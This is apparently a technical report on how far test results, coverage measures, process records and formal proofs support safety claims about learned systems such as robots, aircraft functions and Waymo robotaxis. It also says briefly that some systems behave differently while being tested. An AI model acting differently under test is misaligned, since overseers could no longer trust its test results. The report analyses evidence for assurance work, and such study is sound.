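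Researchers then proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's output range during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a measure, modelled on MC/DC, that checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports several of these measures and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which comes from work on autonomy.

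Evidence that coverage tracks faults was weak from early on. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. In another early study, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could produce less natural test inputs and could even coincide with finding fewer faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of a newer measure, NLC.

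NLC, which dates from 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues argue that it lacks properties that any coverage measure needs: adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and there should be a maximum so that testers know when to stop. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite still includes the first two tests. NLC's designers tried to avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

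Kim and colleagues also questioned the evidence that NLC is better than its rivals. NLC's designers assumed that ordinary test images make a stronger suite than images altered slightly without changing the network's answers, and they credited NLC with ranking the suites in that order. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of suite on 101 versions of a network with deliberate faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered ones exposed 46.

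The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), comes closest to the auditor's question. Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. The alterations were as small as changing "How" to "Htow". If coverage tracks faults, the texts the model got wrong should raise it much more than the texts it still got right.

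Changes to the input text that caused errors raised neuron coverage barely more than harmless changes did. In BERT and similar models, at a threshold of 0.75, the increases were 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points respectively. Across all the measures and types of model, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so there may be a real effect, but it is too small to be of much use. At a threshold of 0.5, BERT had already reached 99.9% coverage on texts that it handled correctly. Coverage depended far more on the threshold than on whether the changes caused errors. On the original texts, Llama-2's coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% at 0.75.

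Coverage was a better indicator of how varied the inputs were. It reflected how widely they were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were divided among categories in 30. An auditor can therefore take a low figure as a sign that a suite is narrow, at least compared with another suite on the same network, but a high figure gives little reason to think that few faults remain. An inactive neuron is also less informative than a line of code that never ran, because a developer can ask which requirement the line implements but usually can't ask this about a neuron.

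### Tracing the data and the training run

Because requirements cannot be traced through the code of a trained network, regulators and standards bodies have turned to the process that produced it. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned, systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new inputs and disturbances.

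Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. For machine learning, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W, which adds a second V for data and training. For the restaurant robot, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The developer writes requirements for the learned part and defines its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. This might include people at any distance from 0 to 10 metres, standing or seated, in bright or dim light.
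2. From these the developer derives requirements for the data, then collects and labels examples and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. The developer trains the network and records the data version, the settings, the software and the resulting parameters.
4. Testers check the trained network against its requirements, using data that played no part in training.
5. Programmers implement the network on the robot's computer by conventional methods and check that the conversion has not degraded it.
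6. Testers check the complete robot against the system requirements.

The new audit trail runs from the requirement through the data requirement, the dataset and the training run to a particular model version and its test results. It can catch some faults that structural coverage misses. An auditor who compares the small network's training data with the required range of 0 to 10 metres would find no examples below 0.4 metres. But this works only for conditions that someone thought to list. If nobody listed mirrored trays, the data can match the list and still contain no examples of them. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, who calls it hard but manageable to prove that training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry in which an aircraft will fly.

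A link from a requirement to a training run shows where the network came from. Unlike the link it replaces, from L1 to two lines of code, it does not show why the robot stops, so the trained model needs checks of its own.

Cofer divides the search for unintended behaviour into three parts. Generalisation concerns inputs within the operational design domain that fall between the training examples, such as a person at 1.05 metres when the data include 0.9 and 1.2. Stability concerns small disturbances, such as a sensor error of one centimetre. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, such as a person almost touching the robot. For generalisation, EASA also asks for quantified bounds on how well the model will perform on new data.

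Guidance outside aviation is similar. In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the safety argument for machine learning in autonomous systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the influences on aviation's planned standard. *Verification of the learned model*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets the objective of demonstrating that the learned model meets its defined safety requirements. The evidence should address all the defined operating scenarios and may come from running the model or analysing it without running it. Test data must be separate from the training data and cover enough of the conditions of use. According to the guidance, models that nobody can explain are hard to analyse.

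### The Collins cruise-level function

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through part of this process with the FAA. The network performs the Recommended Cruise Level function, which advises pilots on the best altitude. Collins used a compact network to replace a conventional algorithm that needed more computation. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function offered no new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. According to Evans, the work with the FAA took more than a year.

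Collins first submitted a white paper to the FAA describing the network's design and intended use, its operational design domain, the training data and how Collins had collected them, the training procedure and tools, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, a document it uses for novel certification questions. The agreement applies to several FAA equipment standards. Collins froze the network after training, so it does not learn in flight.

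This precedent is limited because the function is at Level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. It has that level because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. At Level D, DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage. Cofer explains that software at this level is a "black box", which the developer tests against its requirements with very little evidence about its internal workings and none about unintended functions. The FAA would therefore not have required most of the links that a network lacks from conventional software either. Collins showed that a regulator will accept records of data, training and testing for a minor function, but not what could replace the missing links at Level A.

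Cofer has proposed that simple networks might eventually qualify even there. If a network has only a few numerical inputs with known limits, engineers can test it on a fine grid or prove properties of it mathematically. Checking the small braking network at every millimetre from 0 to 10 metres takes only 10,001 runs and finds the fault. Nobody can do the same for a network that takes camera images.

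### Evidence about the process or about the model

The FAA has reservations about the emphasis on process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the planned standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the deployed model itself. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of each trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

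- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of statistical confidence in its outputs
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

Unlike even a well-kept training log, a sensitivity check on the braking network would show that, just below 1.6 metres, a one-centimetre error in the measured distance changes the speed by 0.19 metres per second.

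The two sides partly agree. EASA also requires tests of the trained model on independent data, and the committee that drafts the standard told the FAA in August 2025 that it takes a "performance-based approach". They differ over how much weight a sound process should carry. Process records are good evidence that the developer took care, but they cannot distinguish the faulty braking network from a sound one trained by the same procedure with a different random seed. Measurements of the finished model can, if the test data include people at 0.2 metres. That depends on how the developer chose the data, which is part of the process. An auditor judging behaviour therefore needs the measurements, and needs the process records to know how far to trust them.

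AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, argues that regulators should judge machine learning by its role in the whole system, and should not hold it to higher safety requirements than conventional software that carries the same risk. This is reasonable for deciding how much risk to accept. But regulators already demand evidence about the internal workings of conventional software at the higher assurance levels, so equal treatment would require developers of networks to supply evidence of similar strength.

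### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the planned standard together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Their joint committee dates from 2019. By August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* working group still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027.

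According to the committee's 2025 plans, the first issue will cover functions up to Level C, which leaves out the two highest levels. It will also cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Many learned policies for robots are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue.

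*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, that public comments closed in March 2026, and that the agency had not responded to them by September. In June 2026, EASA expanded its separate guidance to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present.

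## What passed tests and proofs support

A developer has a finite record of tests and wants to make claims about untested cases. The developer can treat the tests as a random sample of real use and infer a failure rate, or argue that they cover the kinds of situation that matter. For some components, the developer can also use a specially constructed test suite or a mathematical proof to show that a requirement holds for every input in a stated range.

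### From passes to a failure rate

Suppose the restaurant robot has a fixed probability $p$ of failing to stop for a person, and each test is an independent random draw from the encounters it will meet in the restaurant. The probability that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, such a run would be surprising. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. With $\delta$ for this cut-off, the values that remain satisfy

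$$(1-p)^n \ge \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$. After 200 passes without a failure, the bound is 1.5%. A robot that failed at this rate and met 500 people a day would miss seven or eight stops a day. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes without a failure.

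The 95% confidence means that a robot whose true failure rate is above 1.5% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 200 tests. A robot that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 1.5%, because that probability also depends on how likely the different failure rates were before the tests.

### The distance a car would have to drive

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US drivers cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one test, then

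$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have to drive for about 12.5 years without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This estimate comes from a report quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018).

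Even a fleet with half the human fatality rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a much larger figure from Kalra and Paddock of over 11 billion miles, the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fatality rate 20% below the human one.

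Critics have questioned details of the calculation. A commentator on the blog Driverless Future objects that one crash can kill several people, so the number of fatal crashes is a better measure of drivers' failures than the number of deaths. In the year used, 32,166 fatal crashes killed 35,091 people, so counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%, which hardly changes the conclusion. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock do not cite two much older aerospace analyses, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini. Both had already argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates expected of critical software. Li and colleagues put the requirement for self-driving cars at around $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this rate takes 300 million hours without a failure,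 or about 34,000 years for one car driven continuously.

### What the fleets have shown since

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo says that this is still too few to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it does not report them separately. For less rare outcomes, it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

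| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for serious injury or death imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Three is a small count, but the sampling uncertainty is small compared with the difference. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75 crashes, or about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the benchmark rate.

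The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, also found a large difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 driverless crashes probably serious enough for a police report, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The data cover four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own data, which cover a longer period and use other measures, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries in Austin.

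These results support a claim about past deployment, namely that Waymo's fleet injured far fewer people per mile than the average local driver would have on the surface streets of the cities where it operated. Li and colleagues object to safety claims based on distance because a car can follow another down a highway for many miles without meeting any difficulty. This is a fair objection to a mileage total alone, but it has less force against Waymo's comparison because human drivers on the same streets meet similar difficulties.

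The totals are weaker evidence about particular kinds of danger. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with the 13 the benchmark predicts, and the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective actions, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. The state could reasonably call this an "imminent hazard" even if Waymo's injury figures for city streets were correct.

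### Four ways to break the bound

The bound assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use, that the developer reports all of them, and that the system does not change. Test records often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Suppose that 5% of the people the restaurant robot meets use wheelchairs, that the robot never stops for them, and that every dummy in the test suite stands upright. The robot passes all 200 tests, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate, but the true rate is at least 5%. More tests with standing dummies would lower the bound without revealing the fault.

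Repeated tests can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If the developer tested 10 different encounters 20 times each in a simulator that always replays a run identically, there were only 10 independent tests, and the bound is 26%. Repetition can also inflate the number of failures. Li and colleagues describe a test generator whose 330 scenarios included 52 accidents, but only four of these were distinct. The others differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the car. The same problem arises when a developer runs a software agent many times on a few tasks.

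A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the developer runs 20 such batches, the chance of at least one clean batch is 64%. A record of that batch alone looks the same as the record of an honest single attempt. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the developer fixed the number of tests in advance and logged every run, including those stopped early.

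The last assumption is that the system stays the same. Retraining can change a learned policy's behaviour on any input, so strictly the count of passes returns to zero with every new version. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo answers such objections by saying that newer miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data by release would leave too little to analyse, and that each release goes through a separate safety assessment before use. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall record so far, but assessing a new release requires deciding how much the old miles should count.

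### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods can take earlier evidence into account. They start with a prior, which is a view of how likely each failure rate is, and update it with the test results. But nobody can honestly specify a complete prior for a new robot. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues in London developed for critical software, requires much less. An assessor might specify only the probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some very small value $\varepsilon$.

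Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. To find the lowest justified confidence that the rate is at most a larger target $b$, it assumes that a good robot fails at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$ and that a bad one is only just worse than $b$, where tests are least likely to expose it. After $n$ passes, the confidence is

$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

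If an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, and the target is a failure rate of at most 1%, then 76 passes with no failures are enough for 95% confidence that the robot meets the target. The zero-failure bound requires 299. An assessor who is only 50% sure before testing needs 296.

With this method, evidence of careful development can legitimately contribute to a claim about behaviour, since good process records may be a reason for the assessor to choose 90% over 50%. But no formula converts such records into a percentage, and the method is conservative only about what the assessor did not specify. If the 90% is too optimistic, the result can be too. The method's main advantage for an audit is that the assessor states the judgement as a number that others can dispute.

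### Making rare failures common

Another way to reduce the number of tests needed is to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct the results for the difference. Li and colleagues describe two such methods. One is importance sampling, in which the tester draws cases from a different distribution and weights each result by the ratio of the case's probability in reality to its probability in the tests.

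Suppose a person steps out less than half a metre from the restaurant robot in one encounter in 10,000. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters and makes half of them close ones, so each close encounter gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If the robot fails in 20 close encounters and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{20\times0.0002}{1000}=0.000004$$

or one in 250,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 250,000 encounters to produce one such failure on average.

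The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The 500 ordinary encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate in such encounters is below about 0.6%, a bound 1,500 times the estimate. If the robot also fails in one ordinary encounter in 1,000, perhaps because of mirrored trays, the tester will probably not notice, and the estimate will be far too low. Any error in the figure of one in 10,000 also makes the estimate wrong.

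Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. If the robot comes within a metre of a person in 1% of runs, within 20 centimetres in 5% of those, and touches the person in 2% of those, the probability of contact is $0.01\times0.05\times0.02$, or one in 100,000. A few hundred or thousand runs at each step can estimate these percentages. The method works well when near misses lead gradually to accidents, but it can miss failures with no warning stage, such as a network that suddenly stops recognising a person.

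### Covering the situations

Random tests from ordinary use are mostly uneventful, so testers also choose cases deliberately and need a way to tell whether they have chosen enough. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compares several measures, using the example of a car that has to overtake an unusually wide vehicle. System coverage, which includes structural coverage, may miss this case if no part of the program deals with it, and requirements coverage misses it if nobody wrote a requirement for it.

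Scenario coverage is the share of a set of representative event sequences that the tests include. In one such sequence, a car pulls out, brakes and turns. These sequences are usually few and fixed, whereas real traffic reacts to what the tested car does. Hawkins and Alexander therefore prefer situation coverage. A situation consists of a starting state and rules for how it develops, and situation coverage is the share of all possible situations that the tests include.

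Hawkins and Alexander described each simulated road map by three distances, such as the distance from the car to its destination, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave $6^3 = 216$ cells. Their generator produced 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. A second generator had the same computing time and ran every map it produced. They used both to test a simple rule-based car in which they had planted seven faults.

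The guided tests filled about 80% of the cells and the random tests filled 36%, but both found all seven faults. On average, a guided map exposed 5.05 faults and a random map 4.50. In a further experiment, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs exposed faults. Hawkins and Alexander point out that the faults were easy to find and that the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without the faults. The experiment was therefore not a strong test of the idea, but it gives an auditor no reason to treat high situation coverage as evidence of few faults.

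Using one test per cell assumes that all the situations in the cell would reveal the same faults. This may be false if the cells are defined only by three distances, for example, because each cell then includes both dry and wet roads. Adding more features soon makes full coverage impossible, since ten features with six levels each give about 60 million cells. A list of cells is still some evidence of care because it shows which conditions the developer considered and lets an outsider look for missing ones.

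### Tests that no car could pass

Many testers look for the hardest situations, assuming that a car that can handle those can handle the rest. Li and colleagues argue that many of these tests are invalid because no vehicle could pass them. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If a test starts the car 8 metres from a merge, just as another vehicle is about to arrive there, the car may be unable to stop in time or to get through first.

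Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents that the test generator AV-Fuzzer produced. Other vehicles were at fault in 151 of them. In another analysis, the tested car was not responsible for 25 of 104 accidents in a widely used driving benchmark. Li and colleagues propose using the car's braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest case it can still handle, then testing around that point.

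Removing tests that a calculation shows are impossible to pass makes the test suite fairer to the developer, but it narrows what the results can support. The calculation assumes that other drivers obey the rules and that the road has no temporary construction sites. California barred Waymo from freeways partly because its cars drove into such sites. A claim about how many people will be hurt also has to count crashes that other drivers cause. Waymo's crash figures do this by including every crash regardless of fault. If a developer removes a failed test as impossible, the verification record should include the calculation that justified it.

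Tests can also be too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 metres further from the merge point than the other, they will miss each other even if the tested car ignores the other car. Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the car can pass only by changing its speed.

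### The case between two passes

Even well-chosen tests support a wider claim only if the system behaves consistently. Li and colleagues checked for this consistency in simulation, using four conventional self-driving programs with separate modules and four learned systems that turn sensor data into driving decisions. All four learned systems sometimes passed a hard case but failed an easier one, for example with the approaching car further away. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the types of scenario where it occurred. Only one of the conventional programs did the same, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

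A second experiment started new tests from states that a car had passed through during a successful run. The conventional program Carla started 11.05 metres from a conflict point at 5 metres per second, with another car 27.6 metres away. It accelerated and crossed safely. After the first 2.7 metres of that run, it was moving at 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly this state, Carla accelerated less and hit the other car.

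Braking was inconsistent too, in seven of the eight programs. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started at 27.5 metres per second than when it slowed through that speed while braking from 30. This is probably because the programs' actions depend on internal values that build up during a run and that the written test case leaves out. It is therefore risky to assume that a case will pass because similar cases passed, even when the written cases look almost identical.

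Such an inference would be justified if the developer knew how much the output can change as the input changes. Suppose a robot commands zero speed when a person is 0.9 or 1.2 metres away. If its commanded speed can change by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of distance, it cannot exceed 0.15 metres per second anywhere between those two points. If the speed can change by 19 metres per second over the same distance, as it does in part of the small braking network described earlier, the limit is 2.85 metres per second, which is too high to be useful. A few more tests cannot establish a limit on the rate of change, because such a limit is a claim about every input.

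### Test suites that catch every fault

For some systems, a finite test suite can support a claim about all inputs. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) call a suite complete if, under stated hypotheses, every correct program passes it and every faulty program fails at least one test.

As a small example, take a stop controller that is either moving or stopped. At each step it receives one of three inputs: "near" (a person is within 1.5 metres), "clear" (nobody is), or "resume" (a waiter has checked the way and pressed a button). "Near" always stops the robot. Once stopped, it must stay stopped until it receives "resume", even if the way becomes clear. Five tests, each starting with the robot moving, are enough:

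| Inputs | Expected outputs |
|---|---|
| clear, clear | go, go |
| resume, clear | go, go |
| near, near, clear | stop, stop, stop |
| near, clear, clear | stop, stop, stop |
| near, resume, clear | stop, go, go |

Together, the five tests apply every input in both states. The final "clear" shows which state the controller has reached, because the controller outputs "go" only if it is moving. Any faulty controller with at most two states will fail at least one test.

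The limit of two states is essential. Suppose a programmer added a counter that makes the robot drive off at the third "clear" after a stop. The controller would still pass all five tests, since none contains three "clear" inputs after a stop. But the counter gives it more than two states, which violates the hypothesis. Testers can allow for extra states with longer tests, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

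Eder and colleagues apply the method to the controller of an autonomous freight train, which brakes, coasts or accelerates depending on its position, its speed and any obstacle. They use the conditions in the controller's model to group the inputs into 28 classes, because some inputs are continuous. With six states, a complete suite has about 600 tests of at most four steps each. The method needs only one example from each class, provided the program uses the same conditions as the model. For safety-critical software the source code has to be available, so an analyst can check the conditions and the number of states.

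A learned policy usually has no such conditions for the analyst to compare. The small braking network stops for a person at 1.2 metres and drives into one at 0.2 metres, although both distances belong to the class "near". A network with memory, or an agent whose next action depends on a long conversation, can have far too many internal states for a useful limit. If the agent picks its outputs at random, passing a test once does not show that it would pass the same test again.

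Eder and colleagues restrict the method to individual software modules, agreeing with critics that complete suites are too large for whole systems. The module tests are also unrealistic as train journeys. They start by switching on the power, take the shortest route to each state and may include a sudden jump to a position near the destination. For the whole train, Eder and colleagues propose separate tests that follow realistic routes and obey the laws of physics. The complete suite can show that the controller brakes whenever the obstacle signal is on, but not that the signal comes on when there is a cow on the track. If a trained network produces the signal, showing that it detects obstacles requires other evidence.

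### Proofs about trained networks

A trained network has no readable rule, but it is an exact mathematical function, so proofs about its behaviour are sometimes possible. A proof needs a property, such as "the commanded speed is zero", and an input region, the set of inputs for which the property should hold. A program called a solver then looks for an input in the region that breaks the property, or shows that none exists.

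For the small braking network, the region might be all distances from 0.4 to 1.5 metres. The first two neurons then output zero, and the third outputs $h_3 = 1.5-d$, which is at most 1.1. The speed is therefore

$$v=\max(0,\ h_3-1.1)=0$$

This proof covers infinitely many distances, including 1.05 metres, without testing any of them. If the developer asks the solver to prove the same property for distances from 0 to 1.5 metres, it might return the counterexample $d = 0.2$, where $v = 0.2$.

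Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When the solver reports that none exists, an auditor has to trust the solver or ask for a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler, independent program can check. The few lines above would be a sufficient certificate for the braking network. For larger networks, certificates can be very long, and many solvers do not produce them.

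Most of the difficulty lies in following how the neurons interact. Take the property that the robot never exceeds 0.8 metres per second when a person is between 1.6 and 10 metres away. Here $h_1$ ranges from 0.1 to 8.5 and $h_2$ from 0 to 8.4. A solver that combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$ gets

$$v \le 19\times8.5-19\times0-1.1=160.4$$

This is useless, because the two extremes never occur together. A better solver keeps track of the fact that both depend on the same distance:

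$$v=19(d-1.5)-19(d-1.6)-1.1=0.8$$

Solvers also split the problem into cases according to which neurons output zero. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so for most neurons, practical tools try to determine whether the output is zero without splitting.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its design used a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

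In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for the networks to which the property applied. It found a counterexample to another property. Some of the proofs took more than a day, although each network had only 300 hidden neurons.

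Solvers have since become much faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, gives each tool a set of networks, properties and time limits. By 2023, the best tools could solve all 186 of its ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes each. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though only with very small changes to the input images.

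For ACAS Xu, engineers can write down the region "another aircraft is straight ahead" as limits on five numbers, but nobody can write such limits on pixels for "a person is straight ahead", and faster solvers do not remove this difficulty. Developers therefore usually prove robustness around particular photographs, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If a solver proves this for 940 of 1,000 photographs, the result covers a vast number of images, but all of them look almost the same as one of the 940. A claim about the next person who walks into the restaurant still depends on how the developer chose the photographs, as it does with ordinary tests.

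### Outside the proof

The proof about the braking network concerns the measured distance $d$. If a mirrored tray makes the sensor report 3 metres when the waiter is 1 metre away, the robot can hit the waiter even though the network satisfies the proved property. The proof also covers only the commanded speed, and whether the wheels stop on a wet floor depends on the brakes and the floor. ACAS Xu's properties likewise concern single pieces of advice, and a proof that two aircraft never collide would also have to cover how they move between pieces of advice.

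The property being tested or proved may be incomplete. A robot that never moves satisfies a requirement to command zero speed when someone is near. Li and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which can pass many safety tests by staying where they are. A requirement to stop should therefore be paired with a requirement to move when the way is clear.

Finally, the solver may analyse a slightly different function from the one the robot's computer runs. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of additions. The errors are usually tiny, but they matter when an input is close to the point where the network changes its answer. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT used rounding errors to construct images that changed the answers of networks a solver had certified as robust. A developer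 can prevent this by choosing a solver that allows for rounding, or by proving the property with a margin larger than the possible error. The verification record should state which arithmetic the proof assumed, along with the network version, the property and the input region.

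## Whether test results hold for the deployed system

The deployed system often differs from the tested one by much more than rounding errors, which are usually minor. The developer may have tested in a simulator, changed the system since, or sold it for use in environments that the tests did not include. Some systems also behave differently when they are being tested. In any of these cases, a claim about how the system performed on the test suite can be true even if the corresponding claim about the deployed system is false.

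### From the simulator to the real vehicle

A simulator approximates the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's movements. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. A simulator that is more benign than reality misses failures that occur on the road, which creates false confidence. A simulator can also create false alarms by producing failures that no real vehicle would have.

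Engineers validate a simulator against measurements from a track or road. They can give a real and a simulated vehicle the same commands and compare the movements, or put both vehicles in the same position and compare the sensor readings. They can also run complete tests in the simulator and in the real world and compare the verdicts.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small model car for all their comparisons of simulated and real driving. When they replayed recorded steering commands, the real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions, probably because the simulator's calibration had relied on right turns. An auditor who saw only the right turns would have found an error of 16 centimetres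 and missed the 81-centimetre error on left turns.

The complete tests used two driving systems. The modular system has separate parts that detect obstacles with a laser sensor, plan a path and steer. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Failed runs | Real car and sensors | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
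|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

With so few runs, the difference between four failures and none for the modular system could be due to chance, but the reversal for the end-to-end system on the same course almost certainly isn't. The simulator produced too few failures for one system and too many for the other, so a fixed safety margin would not have corrected its results. When the modular system received the obstacles' true positions, all eight real runs succeeded, so the fault was in obstacle detection. It did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. Comparing turning circles would not have revealed the fault.

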